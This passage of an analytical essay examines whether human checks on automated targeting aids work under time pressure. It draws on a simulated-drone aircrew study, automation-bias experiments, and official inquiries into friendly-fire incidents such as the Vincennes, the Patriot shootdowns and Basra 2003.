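One remedy is to make people faster and better at checking. In *Cognitive Reinforcement for Aircrew Coordination With Autonomous Collaborative Platforms in Next-Generation Fighters* (Hurault, Jarry and colleagues, 2026), 40 French military aircrew flew a simulated fighter in virtual reality. During each 15-minute low-altitude flight, accompanying drones proposed a target ten times. Each time, a picture showed the target and a reference object, and a statement described where one lay relative to the other. The aircrew had up to 10 seconds to judge whether the statement was correct, and half of the statements were wrong.

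After the first flight, 18 of the aircrew trained for about 45 minutes on an ordinary computer. They judged 160 similar proposals and saw after each one whether they were right, with a compass to help them understand the picture. The other 22 had no training. Everyone flew again 24 hours later.

| Group | Errors before | Errors after | Response time before | Response time after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
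| Trained | 48% | 25% | 7.5 s | 6.0 s |
| Untrained | 51% | 43% | 7.9 s | 7.1 s |

The trained aircrew improved much more than the untrained group in both accuracy and speed. Improving both at once suggests that the training made people better at the judgement itself (a faster drift, in the accumulation model). Workload ratings fell by about the same amount in both groups, so training did not make the flight feel noticeably easier.

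The error rates before training matter at least as much, because about 50% is what guessing between two answers would produce. The aircrew had the formal role of approving targets, but while flying low with 10 seconds per proposal, they could not tell correct proposals from wrong ones. A rule that a human must approve each target would have added no protection against the drones' mistakes. After training, the aircrew still got one proposal in four wrong.

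Hurault and colleagues do not report separately how often people accepted wrong proposals and rejected correct ones, so the study can't show whether training reduced automation bias. The aircrew were also tested on the same kind of judgement they had practised, and practice with compass directions may not help a gunner decide whether a man is holding a pipe or a launcher. The researchers did not vary the time limit, so it is unknown whether training protects people when they have less time. Even the trained aircrew took 6 seconds per proposal, twice as long as a man might stay at a window.

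### Why unhurried tests leave the hurried case open

People rely little on an aid under particular conditions, and time pressure changes several of them, most clearly how well people judge on their own. In the Australian clips with guns and phones, cadets decided correctly about nine times out of ten with clear footage, so they had little to gain from a label. With only a two-second glimpse, they might do much worse alone, and a label of the same quality could then be worth following. In the alien-medicine puzzles, where researchers did vary time pressure, people followed flawed advice more often under a countdown when the advice appeared with the puzzle.

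The West Point cadets also had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice, and the software then reminded them of that answer, which probably helped them resist wrong advice. A gunner whose sight marks a man as soon as he appears has no chance to form an answer first. The Australian labels also appeared on the screen at the same time as the person, but those cadets had time to examine the person for themselves.

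Both experiments also used advice that was wrong about half the time. An army would not knowingly field such an aid, and soldiers would soon stop using it if it did. Soldiers may be more likely to follow a more accurate aid when it is wrong. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review in which people made more automation bias errors when the automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A crew that has seen 50 correct marks in a row may check the next one less carefully, especially if checking means looking away from another window.

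Time pressure could also make people rely less on AI advice, as it usually did when Cao and colleagues gave people less time to reconsider an answer. Hurried West Point cadets might therefore have kept even more of their first answers, right or wrong. Soldiers who have learned to distrust a label might not look at it when they are short of time. If the Australian cadets who mistook a camera for a rifle had done this, they would have missed a correct label that could have stopped them from shooting.

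## Official inquiries into real misidentifications

Inquiries into real shootings cover things that experiments leave out, such as the fear of death, messages that never arrived and wrong maps. But investigators have to reconstruct what a crew saw and believed after everyone has learned the outcome. They can often establish what information reached the crew and roughly how long the crew had. Claims about stress and confirmation bias concern why the crew misjudged that information, which is much harder to establish.

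### Crews without automated advice

On the night of 25 March 2003, during the British advance on Basra, one Challenger 2 tank fired on another and killed two soldiers. *Smith and others v The Ministry of Defence* (2013), a UK Supreme Court judgment on whether victims could sue, gives the timing. The tank that fired had crossed to the enemy side of a canal just after midnight. At about 00:50, its commander saw two hot spots through his thermal sight and thought they might be men moving in and out of a bunker. They were British soldiers on top of a tank beside a dam. The commander described the place to a sergeant, who could not find the hot spots because the description was wrong. The commander then saw four more hot spots, and the sergeant gave him permission to fire. The first shell, at about 01:20, landed short but blew the men off the tank.

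The commander had half an hour between the first sighting and the first shot, whereas the laboratory studies tested split-second decisions. His sight correctly showed him warm objects, and the four extra hot spots were evidence that more people were there, but not that they were enemies. He did not know that a British unit was at the dam, and he was disorientated and did not realise that he was firing back across the canal.

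The fatal second shot followed within minutes. Gadsden and Outteridge (2006), two British defence analysts, report that the crew saw a tank reversing in the same place and took it for an enemy vehicle. A friendly crew would back away from an explosion as readily as an enemy crew, so the movement was not evidence of hostility. The sighting was arguably a reason for doubt, because the commander had expected men at a bunker, not a vehicle. The military Board of Inquiry found that the crew had not completed the identification procedure correctly. The finding is compatible with confirmation bias but does not establish it.

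The Board also found many earlier failures. Planners did not know about the dam, which appeared on one series of maps but not on another. Units did not brief their boundaries properly, and the crew mostly reported the hot spots without grid references. The tank's map orientation, gun position indicator and laser rangefinder were inaccurate. Accurate plotting would have shown that the target was on the friendly side of the canal.

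The infantry company's headquarters had split up that night, and its second-in-command did not have enough time to keep up with boundary changes. Time pressure on a staff officer can therefore contribute to a gunner's mistake even when the gunner is not rushed. An experiment that varies only how long the gunner looks cannot detect this effect.

The coroner put most of the blame on one officer, according to the BBC's *Soldiers' deaths 'were avoidable'*. The officer said he had told his men about two friendly tanks nearby, but the men said they never got the message. The coroner found no evidence that anyone had passed it to the tank commander, and a crucial radio log had gone missing.

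Less is known about the Israeli tank fire that killed five paratroopers in Jabalia, northern Gaza, on 15 May 2024, because the available findings come from the army's initial investigation and early press reports. The paratroopers had moved into the area that morning with an armoured force, according to Israel Hayom's *IDF investigating tragic friendly fire incident after tank kills 5 troops* (2024). Benson (2024) reports in *5 Israeli Soldiers Killed in Friendly Fire Incident* that they had told the tank crews they were setting up a post in a building. Two tank shells hit the building at about 7 p.m., according to the military statement in L'Orient Today's *Israel says five troops killed in north Gaza friendly fire*.

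Israeli tank crews killed five of their own army's soldiers in Gaza after seeing the barrel of a weapon in a building's window and directing each other to fire, according to an army statement carried in a CBS News report on the deaths. The Jerusalem Post (2024) reports that dozens of rocket-propelled grenade attacks had put the crews under extreme pressure, and that they had orders to keep every hatch closed, which limited their view. The building was only 10 to 20 metres away, according to The Media Line's *5 IDF Soldiers Killed in Gaza Friendly Fire Tragedy*.

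The crews correctly identified a weapon but were wrong about whose it was. Software that labelled the barrel "weapon" would also have been correct, but it would not have saved anyone. The crews' agreement was a weak check because both were judging the same barrel.

The initial findings do not establish how long the crews watched the window, or whether they never received the paratroopers' message themselves, forgot it, or confused one building with another. If stress impairs working memory, a crew under rocket fire might well forget who is in which building, but closed hatches would have limited a calm crew's view too.

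A false expectation can also spread from one unit to another. On 30 March 2003, the crew of a British landing craft on a river south of Basra came under fire and reported an unidentified vessel heading towards friendly troops at a crossing point. Gadsden and Outteridge report that those troops were already expecting a hostile vessel when another British landing craft later came into view. Its crew had lowered the mast and ensign to make the craft less visible, which also made it harder to recognise. The troops hit it with a missile, killing a marine. They had good reason to expect an enemy, and the Board of Inquiry blamed poor planning, an unclear chain of command and unreliable communications.

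### The *Vincennes* and Klein's objection

The best-known combat error attributed to biased judgement is that of the American cruiser USS *Vincennes*, which shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf on 3 July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The crew was already fighting Iranian boats and had only minutes to decide whether the aircraft was an attacking F-14 fighter. The ship's system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending.

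The US Navy's inquiry, known as the Fogarty report, concluded that stress and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major role. Crew members became convinced that they were facing an F-14 after someone reported a brief Mode II signal, a transponder reply associated with military aircraft. The inquiry suggested that one of them then unconsciously made the data fit this belief, a process it called "scenario fulfillment". The National Research Council's *Cognitive Biases* (2015) likewise names confirmation bias as a possible contributing cause. It adds that the crew had reason to be tense. In 1987, an Iraqi jet attacked the USS *Stark*, whose crew had judged it non-hostile, and killed 37 sailors.

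Gary Klein, the psychologist who studied fire commanders, rejects this diagnosis in his book *Sources of Power*. *Gary Klein on confirmation bias in heuristics and biases research* (Collins, 2018) reproduces his argument. In Klein's view, the crew risked their own lives by waiting until the last moment, hoping the pilot would answer their warnings. He also thinks they had good reason to expect a military aircraft. In the month before, US forces in the region had challenged aircraft by radio 150 times. According to the Fogarty report, 83% of these challenges went to Iranian military aircraft and only 1.3% to commercial ones.

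Klein then imagines that the crew had held fire and an F-14 had hit the ship. He argues that researchers would have called the decision to hold fire biased too, because the crew would have ignored the base rate. Bias explains neither outcome if it can be used to explain either one after the event.

The figures partly support Klein. They correspond to about 125 military aircraft and 2 commercial ones, or odds of 64 to 1. Collins doubts that the share of challenged aircraft is the right base rate. Crews presumably had no need to challenge airliners they had already recognised, so the count leaves out most civilian traffic. But the *Vincennes* had challenged this aircraft, so the aircraft belongs to the group Klein counts.

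A more serious problem with the comparison is that most military aircraft do not attack. If none of those 125 did, the true rate of attack among such aircraft was probably no higher than about 2.4%. On an ordinary day, an attack would then have been at most one and a half times as likely as an airliner. The battle made an attack more likely than usual, but the size of that increase can't be estimated from the 150 challenges.

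A base rate also cannot justify misreporting what a display shows. Suppose, in Klein's favour, that every Iranian military aircraft was an attacker. Suppose too that a climb is 20 times as likely from an airliner as from an attacking fighter, and a descent 10 times as likely from the fighter. With these invented numbers, the report about altitude makes a large difference:

| What the crew hears about altitude | Odds of a fighter against an airliner |
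|---|---|
| Nothing | 64 to 1 |
| Climbing (correct) | 3 to 1 |
| Descending (false) | 640 to 1 |

A crew that heard the correct report could still reasonably believe that the aircraft was probably a fighter. Klein is therefore right that a sound expectation can survive contrary evidence. But firing requires more than "probably". If a mistaken shot kills 290 people and a missed attack kills 37, as on the *Stark*, firing saves lives on average only when a fighter is about eight times as likely as an airliner. The correct report puts the odds below that level and the false one puts them far above it. (The captain could not know how many people were on board, and an attack might have killed many more than 37, so the threshold is only an illustration.)

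Klein also doubts that trained people would distort clear numbers to fit what they expected. An ordinary slip, such as reading out the altitude of a different aircraft, could have the same result. The inquiry could establish that the report was false, but not that the crew's expectation caused it.

His complaint that nobody can win is fair if people decide what counts as bias after seeing the outcome, but not if they decide beforehand. A crew that judges the odds correctly can still shoot down an airliner, or hold fire and be hit, without being biased. Bias means giving an expectation more weight than past experience supports, or altering the evidence to suit it. By that standard, the *Vincennes* crew could defend its belief that the aircraft was military, but not the altitude report.

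### When the machine was wrong or silent

Unlike the *Vincennes* crew, who misreported correct data, the crew of an American Patriot missile battery in Kuwait acted on a wrong classification. On 22 March 2003, they shot down a British Tornado returning to base, killing both airmen. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* states that the battery had wrongly identified the jet as an Iraqi anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars.

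The battery's crew had about one minute to react, according to Gadsden and Outteridge. The Army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and their training had not focused on recognising false alarms. The system's criteria for a missile were so broad that the Tornado's flight path met them. The Tornado's transponder also had a fault that the aircrew did not know about, so it did not reply when the battery interrogated it.

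Caplin (2004), the British minister who presented the findings to Parliament, said that there was no single cause. The American Forces Press Service (2004) reported that the American investigation found the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and had not been negligent.

The Tornado case is a weaker example of automation bias than it seems, because the crew had very little other evidence. Some of the crew's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could not see the wider air picture. They also lacked the codes for a second method of identifying friendly aircraft. The lack of a transponder reply may have seemed to confirm that the Tornado was a threat, but it was not separate evidence, because the system would not have classified the aircraft as a threat if the transponder had replied.

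In the same war, another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F-18 after an order to ready the launchers, not simply because its crew accepted a wrong classification. Hawley (2017), in *Patriot Wars*, draws on more than 35 years of work on the system as an engineering psychologist. He explains that after the loss of the Tornado, Patriot units kept their launchers on standby, apparently because commanders wanted a second look before the system fired. Radar interference then produced a false missile track, and an officer ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. The batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired.

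The extra human step failed as a check because the officer did not know, or did not remember, what his order would do. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, found that Patriot's operation was largely automatic and recommended the usual remedy of giving operators more control. *Not by widgets alone*, in Armed Forces Journal, reports that an Army research team had recommended the same and had also called for a review of how much expertise crews need. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado would also have needed better information, because a minute of control would have been of little use if they couldn't tell whether the system was right.

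The lack of a response from an automated system can also reinforce a false belief. In April 1994, two American F-15 pilots shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq in clear weather, killing all 26 people on board. The pilots did not expect friendly aircraft because the rules barred any from entering the zone before the fighters had swept it. Rafferty, Stanton and Walker (2009), in *Fratricide*, describe several signs that seemed to confirm this expectation. The controllers in a radar aircraft mentioned no friendly traffic, and the helicopters did not respond to electronic identification. The pilots then flew past for a closer look and mistook the Black Hawks for Iraqi helicopters, partly because extra fuel tanks had changed their outline.

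Rafferty and colleagues argue that each sign strengthened the belief until only a direct contradiction could have changed it. But the signs were weaker than they looked. The controllers had assumed that the helicopters had landed and removed them from their screens, so their silence did not mean that they had searched and found nothing. Even if the pilots weighed each sign fairly, they could have become far too certain by counting several missing warnings as separate proofs that there were no friendly aircraft in the zone. The visual pass was the only point at which they clearly had contrary evidence, and they misread it.

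### What investigators blame

Most of the causes that investigators record lie outside the head of the person who fires. Outteridge's team at the British defence company QinetiQ went through ten friendly-fire incidents from 1991 to 2003, mainly using Board of Inquiry reports, and sorted every contributing problem into 12 categories. The counts add up to 200 problems, listed here with the two categories closest to the shooter's own judgement first:

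| Category | Problems recorded |
|---|---|
| Misidentification | 25 |
| Cognitive factors | 22 |
| Communications and information | 42 |
| Command and control | 27 |
| Procedures | 27 |
| Teamwork | 15 |
| Preparation before deployment | 14 |
| Situational awareness | 10 |
| Four other categories, including equipment | 18 |

Misidentification and cognitive factors together make up less than a quarter of the total. But the counts don't measure importance, because a single misjudgement at the moment of firing can matter more than five faults in a briefing. The analysts also sorted the problems using their own judgement, and say that their scheme understates poor situational awareness. Time pressure is not one of the 12 categories, so the table can't show how often it contributed.

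Investigators may also find a cause because they know to look for it. Yates and colleagues give the example of a researcher who concluded that stress had probably contributed to an air crash in Canada. He knew about the effects of stress from his earlier work, so he would have been alert to signs of it. Yates and colleagues call a similar suggestion about the *Vincennes* crew a conjecture.

Knowing the outcome makes the warning signs easier to see. A US Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer in the F-18 case because it thought he had enough evidence to stop the engagement after the missile's launch. Hawley calls this an obvious case of hindsight bias. An army could test for this bias by giving reviewers the data from the case mixed with data from correct engagements, without telling them which was which. If the reviewers could not identify the false track in the time the officer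 had, the board expected too much of him.

Inquiries can reach different conclusions about the same event. On 28 March 2003, American pilots attacked British armoured vehicles and killed a soldier after mistaking orange panels on the vehicles for Iraqi missile launchers, according to Reuters. A US inquiry called the attack a "tragic accident", while a British coroner called it "criminal" and said the pilots should have flown lower to identify the vehicles, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Soldier's death under U.S. fire called criminal*. The two inquiries differed about what the pilots should have done, and a better record of what the pilots saw would not necessarily resolve that disagreement.

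Claims about what would have prevented a mistake are just as hard to test. The British Parliament's *Select Committee on Public Accounts Twenty-First Report* notes that the Ministry of Defence printed 60,000 target identification cards for the 2003 invasion, but logistical problems stopped their distribution. The Committee thought the cards could have helped to avoid the friendly-fire incidents. Nobody can tell whether they would have, because there are no similar units that did receive the cards to compare against.

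### The decisions nobody counts

Inquiries start from a mistake, so they can't show how often people in the same situation decide correctly. Suppose that investigators examine 20 mistaken shootings and find that the crew was hurried in 16 of them. Haste looks like the main cause. But the same 20 files could come from either of these invented wars:

| | Hurried decisions | Mistaken shootings when hurried | Unhurried decisions | Mistaken shootings when unhurried |
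|---|---|---|---|---|
| War A | 8,000 | 16 (0.2%) | 2,000 | 4 (0.2%) |
| War B | 2,000 | 16 (0.8%) | 8,000 | 4 (0.05%) |

Most mistakes in a war may be hurried even if haste makes no difference, because most decisions are hurried. The same pattern could appear in a war where haste makes a mistake 16 times as likely. Investigators could tell these cases apart only if someone had also counted the correct decisions.

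Patriot is one of the few cases with a rough count of the opportunities for error. The Defense Science Board put the number of coalition flights at 41,000, against only nine engagements of enemy ballistic missiles. It estimated that the some 60 Patriot units in the field could have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If the system had misclassified one flight in 10,000 as a missile, it would have raised about four false alarms for nine real missiles. As on the invented street, when real threats are rare, even a low error rate can make a sizeable share of alarms false.

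By Hawley's count, two of Patriot's 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft. That is 18% of engagements, but about one in 20,000 flights. The crews' error rate differs from both figures because it depends on how often the system marked a friendly aircraft as a threat and the crew overruled it. Hawley mentions anecdotes of such close calls in the 1991 Gulf War, but a rate can't be calculated from anecdotes.

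The mistakes that armies investigate are not a random sample. In August 2026, the Israeli military said it had reviewed 150 incidents involving its troops in Gaza and had reached decisions on five, according to *Israeli military to open criminal probes into 2 Gaza attacks* (Muller, 2026). The five concerned the deaths of a five-year-old girl and her family, of paramedics and of aid workers, and several had drawn international attention. In one, the military said it had mistaken people in an aid convoy for militants. If a crew kills an unknown passer-by under similar conditions, there may be no record to study.

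Friendly-fire inquiries also cover only false alarms. If a crew overlooks a man with a rocket launcher and he kills them, the army will normally record deaths from enemy action and may never learn that the crew had him in view. Gadsden and Outteridge's figures for the 2003 invasion list six British deaths from friendly fire and eight in action. Some of those eight may have followed from a missed threat, but the figures don't show whether any did. An army that learns only from mistaken shootings could make its crews too slow to fire and not notice the deaths that result.

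Near misses would help fill the gap, especially those in which a crew about to fire recognised a friend just in time. Gadsden and Outteridge point out that soldiers are unlikely to admit to near misses in war. Exercises offer a better chance of finding them because instruments can record every shot and observers can question both sides. Soldiers behave differently when nobody can die, and some may even shoot a friend deliberately because of an argument in the bar the night before. But an army could still record how long each target was in view, what any automated aid showed and what the crew decided, including every correct decision to hold fire.
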